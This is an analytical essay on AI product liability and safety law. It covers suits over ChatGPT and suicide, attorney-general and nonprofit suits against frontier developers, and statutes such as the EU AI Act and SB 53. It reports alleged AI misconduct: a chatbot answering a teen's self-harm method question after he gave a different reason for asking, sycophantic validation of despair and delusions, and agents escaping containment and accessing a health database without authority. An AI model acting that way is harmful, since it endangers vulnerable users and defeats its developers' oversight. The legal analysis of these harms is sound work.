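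Ending conversations automatically would also have drawbacks. The Raines cite OpenAI's figure of up to 99.8 percent accuracy for its detection of self-harm content. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the software misclassifies 0.2 percent of those messages and 0.2 percent of all others. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 998 and wrongly flag 1,998, so two thirds of the interruptions would be mistakes. A rule that required several high scores over a period of weeks should make far fewer mistakes, and Adam's account would still have met it on the Raines' figures. A jury would also need to know how people in crisis react when a chatbot cuts them off, because some may have told nobody else.

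The family also wants refusals that users cannot get around. They allege that ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam's questions about methods, then answered once he gave a different reason for asking. Such refusals may be impossible to build, but firmer ones could still count as a safer design.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI once had a stricter rule for conversations about self-harm. According to the plaintiffs' summary, *News Alert* (2025), OpenAI weakened its suicide-prevention safeguards twice before Adam's death to increase engagement. Its guidelines allegedly told the model to refuse such conversations outright until OpenAI replaced them in May 2024. If that is true, the family can propose OpenAI's former rule as the safer design. They would still have to show how well the older models followed it and how much it harmed users who wanted to talk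 about their distress.

The Raines ask the court to order age verification, parental consent and controls, and reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They also want warnings, limits on marketing to minors and quarterly audits. They request these orders under California's unfair competition law, so the list is broader than their design claim. An audit, for instance, is a check on the company, not a chatbot design.

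### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

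This defence is mostly about causation. The design need only be a substantial factor in the harm, so Adam's earlier difficulties would not defeat the claim by themselves. His parents accept that ChatGPT suggested getting help, but object that it then continued the conversation. The referrals may even help their case, because if the system responded to signs of danger 100 times, a stronger response looks more feasible. The family will find it harder to prove that a stronger response would have saved him, since he could have opened a new conversation or looked elsewhere.

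OpenAI has also reportedly argued that GPT-4o passed its safety testing before release. The Raines had already attacked those tests in their original complaint, citing OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in tests with a single harmful question but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have used harder examples, so the drop does not measure the effect of length alone. But people use chatbots in long conversations, and a perfect score on single questions is weak evidence of how safely the model behaves in them.

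How well OpenAI tested its model matters more to the Raines' negligence claim than to strict liability, which does not depend on how careful the company was. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch the day before a Google event, which a jury could find careless.

OpenAI has since added some of the features the family asked for. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the suit, and parents can now receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. OpenAI also announced, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and a planned feature to notify an adult user's chosen contact. Features added later are weaker evidence that a safer design was feasible when OpenAI released GPT-4o than features that already existed then.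 Still, the parental controls came so soon after the suit that they probably did not depend on a technical breakthrough.

### Twelve cases before one judge

*Raine* is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a coordinated proceeding in which one judge manages separate suits that raise common issues. Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination on 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it.

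The original petition covered *Raine* and seven other suits: *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Lacey*, *Enneking* and *Irwin*. Relatives of people who died brought four of those seven. Murphy added *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. He left out another suit because its lawyers had apparently not given proper notice.

According to the lawyers who filed the petition, the original eight suits all allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or safeguards. Their shared design claims concern a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement with users (sycophancy), replies that prolong the conversation, and constant availability. Some of these features have obvious alternatives. For example, OpenAI turned memory on by default but could have left it off until a user chose it.

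Sycophancy is harder to fix because it comes largely from training. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a doubt much like Ramakrishnan's about whether such models fit the usual arguments for a feasible alternative. It cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who has written that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words. This is much less of a problem for proposals such as a memory setting or a rule for ending conversations, which an engineer can describe without explaining the model's choice of words. To propose a less sycophantic model, an expert would probably have to train one or find an earlier version that behaved better.

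Murphy's order paused the cases until a trial judge took over, and stopped further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally sufficient. It did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective. The court appears not to have ruled on the design claims or set a trial date by early December 2026. It may still have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, as the judge in *Garcia* did for Character A.I. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review.

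### A later complaint

Newer complaints rely less on the comparison with copyright. Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, who died by suicide in July 2025. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claims about conflicting instructions, missing safeguards and features that encourage dependence. Its design claim alleges only that safer designs were feasible and leaves out the Raines' copyright argument, but its factual allegations include two better comparisons.

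One proposed design is an earlier version of ChatGPT. When Alice asked about suicidal thoughts in March 2024, it encouraged her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline and make a safety plan. Carrier alleges that the replies became harmful as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it released that May. By July 2025, when Alice objected to crisis lines, the chatbot agreed that calling one could feel dangerous. The earlier version is an attractive alternative because it already existed. But by Carrier's own account, GPT-4o still gave an appropriate answer in January 2025, so the change of model alone does not explain the later replies. Alice had also become more dependent on the chatbot by then, and the earlier version might have responded badly in those conversations too.

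Carrier also alleges that OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable in April 2025 and reversed the update about a week later because the responses were too agreeable. If so, this is some evidence that the company could reduce the behaviour quickly once it chose to. But the reversal came more than two months before her daughter Alice died, so Carrier would have to show that the remaining version was still defective.

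The other comparison is OpenAI's monitoring system. Carrier alleges that the system could score messages, send worrying conversations to human reviewers and alert the police when necessary. Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months, according to her mother, but the system never blocked a conversation. Carrier's account of the review process relies on a page OpenAI published eight weeks after Alice's death, so she would need evidence that the process already worked that way while Alice was using ChatGPT.

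Because Alice was an adult, her mother does not ask for age verification, parental controls or reports to parents. She still asks for conversations about suicide methods to end automatically and for refusals that users cannot get around. The refusals might have helped less in this case, since many of the replies she objects to validated Alice's despair and did not describe a method. In one, ChatGPT told Alice that it would not help her die. Human review is better suited to such a case, but strangers would read intimate conversations, and some users would seriously object to that.

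Carrier also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still deny that ChatGPT caused Alice's death.

Another complaint from June 2026, the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), adds a claim of negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on the job of protecting another person must generally do it with reasonable care. A plaintiff could use that theory against a company that monitors users for signs of crisis and then does nothing, without having to prove that the model should have been designed differently.

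### Victims who were not users

First County Bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Adams was not using the chatbot, so an on-screen warning could not have alerted her. A design that challenged the delusion or ended the conversation might have protected both her and her son.

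The other main case arose from the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman has sued OpenAI on behalf of a victim, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

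The argument is a natural reply to a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone. A design claim may not require the company to have known about a particular user, because a safeguard would apply to everybody. But what the gunman revealed would still matter, because if his messages looked like ordinary questions, a filter for violent intent would have found nothing, and a stricter one might have blocked many innocent users. The Raines have an easier case on this point because OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of their son's messages.

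### Behaviour and capability

The plaintiffs in these suits mostly object to how ChatGPT behaves towards users rather than to what the model can do. The Raines do object that it could describe suicide methods, but they want OpenAI to make it refuse to do so, rather than to remove the knowledge from the model. The Raines and Carrier also seek the deletion of models and data built from certain users' conversations, but that demand concerns how OpenAI obtained the data rather than any dangerous ability.

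The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI's own account that its models refuse requests for instructions on making poison. Pointing to a safeguard OpenAI already uses would help some people injured through a dangerous capability more than others. If OpenAI had such a safeguard for poisons but none for explosives, someone hurt by a bomb could argue that it should have extended the safeguard. Someone hurt by a poison after a user got past the refusal would have a harder case, because OpenAI would already have been using that safeguard. That plaintiff would need to find a better one in another company's product or in research.

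### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida's attorney general sued in June, also alleging misrepresentations.

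The states describe many of the same harms as the families do, including suicide, violence and delusions, and they also criticise sycophancy and humanlike mannerisms. But a claim that OpenAI misled the public does not require proof of a safer design. The company could answer it by describing the risks more accurately, without changing the model.

The states also raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That claim is closer than the families' suits to a complaint about what a model can do.

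## Should a safety duty wait until someone has been harmed?

A safety rule has to specify when a duty begins, what standard it sets, and what happens to someone who breaches it. People arguing about AI often treat these questions as one. Someone who says that developers should be responsible for dangerous capabilities may mean that developers must take precautions as soon as a model has one, that courts should hold them strictly liable, or that other people should be able to sue before anything goes wrong. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

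Tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, already imposes duties before any injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that companies and individuals owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. A driver who reads messages at the wheel breaks that duty even if she gets home safely, but normally nobody can sue her unless she hits something. A harm trigger, which allows a claim only after an injury, therefore delays the remedy, but the duty applies before anyone is hurt.

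Under a capability trigger, a duty begins once someone shows, or has good reason to expect, that a model has a dangerous capability. Such a rule adds little to existing law unless it makes the duty more specific or lets somebody enforce it before anyone is injured.

The design defect test supplies a standard that could apply before or after someone is harmed. An unguarded saw has the same design before and after it cuts someone, and a regulator could compare it with a guarded saw just as well as a jury could. An injury adds proof that the danger was real and identifies a person entitled to sue.

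### Shavell's comparison

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis of this choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, so liability works through the threat of a later bill. Regulation requires the precautions directly, whether or not harm would have followed. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on

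- whether companies or regulators know more about the risks and precautions,
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might cause,
- whether they might escape a suit for harm they had caused,
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability has two advantages over regulation. Companies usually understand their own activities better than regulators do, and most of the costs of liability arise only when harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would often avoid being sued. Shavell concluded that the law should generally use both, in proportions that depend on the activity.

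The harms that worry people most could exceed what any company owns, even a rich frontier developer. Suppose a developer worth 100 billion dollars could spend 500 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The safeguards would prevent 900 million dollars of expected harm, which is more than they cost. But the developer cannot lose more than 100 billion, so the safeguards would reduce its own expected loss by only 90 million, and the threat of liability gives it too little reason to buy them. Van der Merwe and his coauthors make the same point and add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair.

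*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that discussion of liability should begin when the risks are visible, because an AI model's capabilities can create dangers whatever use the developer intended. The paper also discusses the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not make a meltdown less likely.

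Developers may also escape suits because nobody can prove what caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If only one victim in four could trace the harm to the developer, the developer would expect to pay for only a quarter of the damage. Even a traceable claim can take years to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so courts may say little about a model's design until long after its developer has replaced it.

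Compensation also cannot repair some harms, such as deaths from an engineered virus. Damages would not help the people killed, even if the evidence were strong and the developer could afford to pay.

Shavell's point about knowledge is harder to apply. Developers test their models before anyone else can, so they usually learn of a dangerous capability first. On Shavell's analysis this favours liability, because a regulator who knows less may demand the wrong precautions. People often use the same fact to argue for a capability trigger. But the developer's knowledge protects the public only if the developer has a reason to act on it, and a company that could not pay damages, or would probably not be sued, has less reason to. A duty to report what developers find would give some of that knowledge to people with different incentives.

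Tort law has advantages too. A court can consider each case on its facts after the event, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Van der Merwe still prefers regulation if governments must choose one, and treats tort as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards.

### Arguments for waiting

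The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who can use it, what they want and what stands in their way. A model that can find serious flaws in software poses little danger on an isolated laboratory computer, more as a public service, and still more once anyone can download its weights. A rule based on capabilities alone would burden harmless research.

Supporters of a simple capability trigger can answer that the capability only starts the duty, and that what the duty requires could still depend on the risk. The laboratory with the isolated computer, for example, might satisfy it by keeping good locks and records. This answer works well for a rule that requires reasonable precautions, but not for one that forbids the capability itself.

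The same ability may also protect people. A hospital's security staff could use the model to find flaws in their network before an attacker does. If attackers already have other tools, withholding the model might hurt the hospital more than the attackers. A developer could instead give defenders access first, or check who its customers are. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small clinic would probably get access later than a large bank.

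Predictions of harm can also be wrong. A model may describe every step of a laboratory procedure correctly and still be of little use to a novice who lacks the manual skill to carry it out. Supporters of acting before anyone is harmed reply that delaying a safe model is a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer can end a delay but cannot take back published weights. Opponents answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a model helps find a treatment. The supporters' argument is more convincing for a short delay and a very large potential harm than for an indefinite ban.

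The hardest objection to answer is that a duty without an injury has no natural limit. Courts use the injury to decide who may sue, over which event and for roughly how much. Without one, almost anybody could sue over almost any powerful technology. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, attributes the difficulty to American courts' reluctance to speculate about what might kill people. Courts are more comfortable stopping someone from doing roughly the same thing that has already killed people.

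A legislature can limit a safety duty that applies before anyone is harmed by listing the capabilities it covers and giving one agency the power to enforce it, as some AI statutes partly do. But this solution gives judges no reason to create an open-ended claim for private plaintiffs.

### Recalls of cars that had hurt hardly anyone

Since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, American law has required vehicle manufacturers to act on some defects before they cause injuries. A manufacturer must notify owners of a safety-related defect, and since 1974 it has generally had to repair the defect free of charge. Three disputes with General Motors in the 1970s show how these duties work. All three came before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

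Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, considered wheels that had collapsed on pickup trucks. The government began investigating after the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident that injured someone. General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. Judge Leventhal held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from abuse that the manufacturer could foresee. The government does not have to identify an engineering mistake. General Motors could still win by proving that unforeseeable overloading caused the failures, so the case went back to the trial court.

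In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia interpreted "a significant number" as any quantity more than trivial. Leventhal also read the Act's phrase "unreasonable risk" to require a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. This is close to the risk-utility test, but the government can use it without an injured plaintiff.

The D.C. Circuit decided the second dispute, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), which concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. General Motors had sold six times as many replacements for those models as for cars of adjacent years, and a driver whose part broke lost control of the car. The company stressed that it had no reports of deaths or injuries. Its expert predicted that the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury and,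 with a probability below 1 percent, a death. The majority still found an unreasonable risk of accidents.

Leventhal dissented in part because he thought the case needed a new trial. But he wrote that if the case had arisen when the cars were new, proof of the defect would have justified a notice "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed."

*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Wright, 1977) concerned carburettors whose plugs could fall out and spill petrol into the engine. Owners had reported at least 665 fires. The trial judge had held that no collision or death was necessary (Center for Auto Safety, *United States v. General Motors (Defective Quadrajet Carburetors)*). On appeal, General Motors forecast no more than three further injuries. Judge Wright replied that the vehicle safety Act exists to prevent serious injuries from established defects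 before they occur.

He also described an earlier mistake. Around 1970 the safety agency decided not to order a notice, largely because General Motors predicted that failures would fall sharply. The prediction was badly wrong, and the agency did not order the notice until 1974. A decision to wait also rests on a forecast, often one made by the company, so unreliable forecasts are a problem for waiting as well as for a capability trigger.

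Recall law is still quite different from a rule that imposes a safety duty because of what a model can do. In each of these cases, parts had broken on the road before the government acted. Leventhal's partial dissent would also have accepted tests showing that a part was likely to fail under normal conditions, which is closer to a laboratory evaluation of a model. But a model that explains how to make a poison has done what the user asked, so it has not failed as a broken part has. A safeguard that testers repeatedly get past might be a better parallel, since it has a record of failures even if nobody has been poisoned.

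### Reporting a hazard

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a company's duty to report a hazard can arise before anyone is harmed, because it depends on what the company knows. Section 15(b) requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission's regulations generally allow 24 hours to report, after up to ten working days to investigate if the company needs them.

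A company may have to report a hazard before anyone is injured. Under the regulations, companies should consider engineering data and information from independent laboratories as well as complaints and lawsuits. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be results from its own capability evaluations and from outside testers. The burden is fairly light, since a company can report a hazard while denying that its product is defective.

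The regulations also give the example of a knife. Its sharp blade can seriously injure someone, but the sharpness is not a defect, because the knife needs it to work and its usefulness outweighs the risk. A developer could make the same argument about a model that finds flaws in software. But the comparison is weaker where the developer can choose its users. A knife is equally sharp for everyone who uses it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can offer some abilities only to customers it has checked.

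The Act would probably need amending to serve this purpose for AI. It covers articles made for consumers, a category that may not include chatbots and almost certainly does not include models that a company uses only internally.

### Pacemakers and brain scans

European law has gone further and allowed compensation for a defect without proof that it existed. In 2005 a manufacturer warned doctors that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers might gradually degrade, which could drain the battery early and stop the device without warning. Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced, and nobody examined the old ones for the fault. The patients' health insurers sued Boston Scientific, which had taken over the business, for the cost of replacing the original devices.

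In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court may treat a pacemaker as defective if it belongs to a series with a potential defect, without proof that the particular device has the defect. The judges relied on how vulnerable the patients were and how serious a failure would be. They also held that a replacement operation counts as damage if it is necessary to overcome the defect. The recitals to the EU's new Product Liability Directive adopt a version of the first rule, for a product from the same series as one already proven defective.

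The reasoning about the series applies easily to AI models, since every copy of a model has the same parameters, but the reasoning about damage is harder to apply. The patients had undergone surgery, so the insurers could point to a bodily injury as well as a risk. Suppose a developer releases a model that can break into hospital networks, and a hospital pays for emergency security work before anyone attacks it. The hospital has also spent money to avoid a danger, but its loss is purely financial, which the directive does not cover.

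American courts have considered a similar problem in claims for medical monitoring, in which a healthy person asks a defendant to pay for tests. In *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984), a case about children who survived an air crash, a federal appeals court gave the example of a man knocked down by a careless motorcyclist. Doctors recommend scans to check for a head injury, and the scans find nothing. It seems fair that the motorcyclist should still pay for them.

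California accepted claims for the cost of medical monitoring in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), brought by people whose well water contained toxic waste from a landfill. They had to show that the need for monitoring was a reasonably certain consequence of their exposure and that the monitoring was reasonable, based partly on how much their risk of disease had risen. Other courts have rejected monitoring claims. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow a lump-sum award under a federal statute for a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust but had no symptoms. The justices worried that tens of millions of people might have similar claims. Michigan's supreme court rejected monitoring claims under state law in 2005.

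Medical monitoring claims depend on exposure, which replaces injury as the limit on who can sue. Exposure distinguishes the families near the landfill, who drank the water, from people in the next town. A model that can help make a biological weapon exposes nearly everyone to some extra risk without singling out any group, so medical monitoring gives little support to private suits over a capability alone.

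### When nothing has gone wrong

American courts usually reject product claims from buyers whose own product has worked properly. In *Bridgestone/Firestone* (2002), owners of Ford Explorers and Firestone tyres that had not failed sought compensation because the risk of failure had lowered the value of what they bought. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court, treated injury as a requirement of tort law in every state. Another federal appeals court took the same approach in *O'Neil v. Simplicity* (2009), which involved a baby's crib that had not failed. A defect in the product line was not enough, which is roughly the opposite of the European ruling on pacemakers. Some courts do let buyers claim that they overpaid, but those claims concern the bargain rather than safety.

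Easterbrook argued on economic grounds that companies would pay twice if they had to compensate buyers for the risk as well as the injuries. Suppose a defect gives each of 10,000 buyers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million-dollar injury. About ten buyers will be hurt, and fully compensating them will cost 10 million dollars. If every buyer could also claim 1,000 dollars for having run the risk, the company would pay 20 million dollars for 10 million dollars of harm.

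That argument assumes that the injured people will eventually be fully compensated. It fails for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody able to prove the cause. Even so, small payments to millions of users would not make the model safer. A court order to fix the model would make it safer, but the trial judge in the tyre litigation refused to order a recall, holding that Congress had given that job to the safety agency. The precedents therefore support basing a duty on what a model can do mainly where the duty is owed to a regulator. The developer would have to test for dangerous abilities, report them and take reasonable precautions.

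The closest AI ruling is *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who represented himself, asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. His claims included defective design, negligent design, failure to warn and public nuisance. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI before it did harm.

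The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a personal stake in the dispute. A federal plaintiff who wants an order against future conduct must face an injury that is "certainly impending." Hunt had alleged that AI could disrupt jobs and tourism, spread misinformation and misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The judge found these harms too speculative and no different for him than for other residents, and held that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. She quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal judge had reminded plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting." She also found that Hunt had not explained how removing OpenAI would help if similar companies stayed.

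Hunt's case was a weak test of the capability argument because he relied on broad social effects, not on evidence that a particular model could harm him in a specific way. The judge let him amend the design claims because he might conceivably be able to describe a concrete and imminent injury. A hospital with test results showing that a model could shut down the hospital's network would have a better chance, but it would still have to show that an attack was imminent.

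### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs seek orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks another law, and the groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

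Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- using AI to build better AI in a repeating cycle (recursive self-improvement),
- building AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work (artificial general intelligence) or far exceeds them (superintelligence),
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe,
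- releasing models that break into other people's computers,
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

A ban on developing artificial general intelligence would be a pure capability trigger, since it would apply whatever safeguards the developer used. The claim about hacking is much closer to ordinary tort law. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, cites as evidence the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, which supports the argument that developers could not pay for the worst harms.

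The groups do not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, because this is not a product liability claim. That helps them, but it also means nobody has to compare a model with a safer one. An order to halt development altogether would raise the question of whether having frontier models is better than having none, and the models' benefits would count heavily against the order.

Standing will be an early obstacle. The federal limits that defeated Hunt do not bind California's courts, but since 2004 private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms these models could cause. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association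 had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The groups will need to show that they spent the resources responding to the companies' practices, not preparing the lawsuit. Suing five companies together partly answers the objection that stopping one developer would change little, although developers elsewhere could continue.

The companies will probably also argue that the dispute is not ripe, meaning that it is too early for a court to decide because it depends on events that may never happen. The statute helps the groups because it allows an order against someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Past hacking incidents also help, but they are better evidence for an order about containing agents than for one about superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. Even if the claims are ripe, California judges can decline to issue orders under this law when the case would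 draw them into complex policy that a legislature or agency could handle better. They would have an obvious reason to decline a request to supervise the future of an industry.

State attorneys general do not have to show that they lost money themselves. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, but without a ruling, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

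In the nonprofits' case, none of the companies had filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled on whether the groups could sue.

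## Which AI rules already begin with what a model can do?

Legislators have been more willing than courts to impose safety duties on frontier developers before anyone is hurt. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose such duties and are in force as of December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a model bill that would bring capability into product liability law.

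| Instrument | What triggers the duty | What it requires | Standard | Is harm needed? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | State-of-the-art evaluation; a code of practice offers one way to comply | No | Regulator can require changes and fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
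| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The developer's own framework | No | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | The developer's own framework, plus any state rules | No | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
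| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, capability assessment, safeguards, audits | Reasonable care; no release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Not for a court order; the main penalties needed harm or an imminent threat | Court orders, damages, penalties of up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute |
| Future of Life Institute bill (proposal) | Ability to cause death or other serious harm without human control | Keeping records; otherwise nothing before a claim | State product liability law plus listed factors | Yes | Damages |

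### Computing power as a stand-in

The AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 1047 all pick out models partly or wholly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. The formula counts tokens without regard to their subject, so the smaller model would stay below the thresholds even if much of its training data came from virology journals.

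Legislators accept this crudeness because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how far in advance developers could tell whether a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders could check. A definition based on capability does badly on all three. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a duty to test only dangerous models would be circular, because the developer would have to run the tests to learn whether the duty applied.

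The legal test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California and New York instead define frontier models by computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not qualify under either statute, whatever its capabilities.

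The American definition also leaves out most people who adapt someone else's model. SB 53 covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power. A small company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to plan cyberattacks would use a tiny fraction of that. California's legislators recognised part of the problem, writing in their findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed.

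### The European duties

The AI Act regulates many AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Kierans and colleagues contrast these with general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose duties come from underlying capabilities. The European Commission also considers reach when deciding whether to designate a model, and the Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to Commission guidance, some models below the computing threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

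artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the duties. A provider, the Act's term for a company that supplies a model, must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. The duty to mitigate does not depend on an injury, because reasonably foreseeable effects on health or safety are enough to make a risk systemic.

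Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted, gives more guidance. Under its safety chapter, companies should define risk tiers by what a model can do, decide beforehand which risks they would accept, and hold back if the risks turn out to be higher. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties, at least until a harmonised European standard exists.

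Providers must assess risks that arise during development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company that kept its most capable model in-house could probably argue that Article 55 did not apply, much as it could against a product liability claim. SB 53 deals with internal use more directly.

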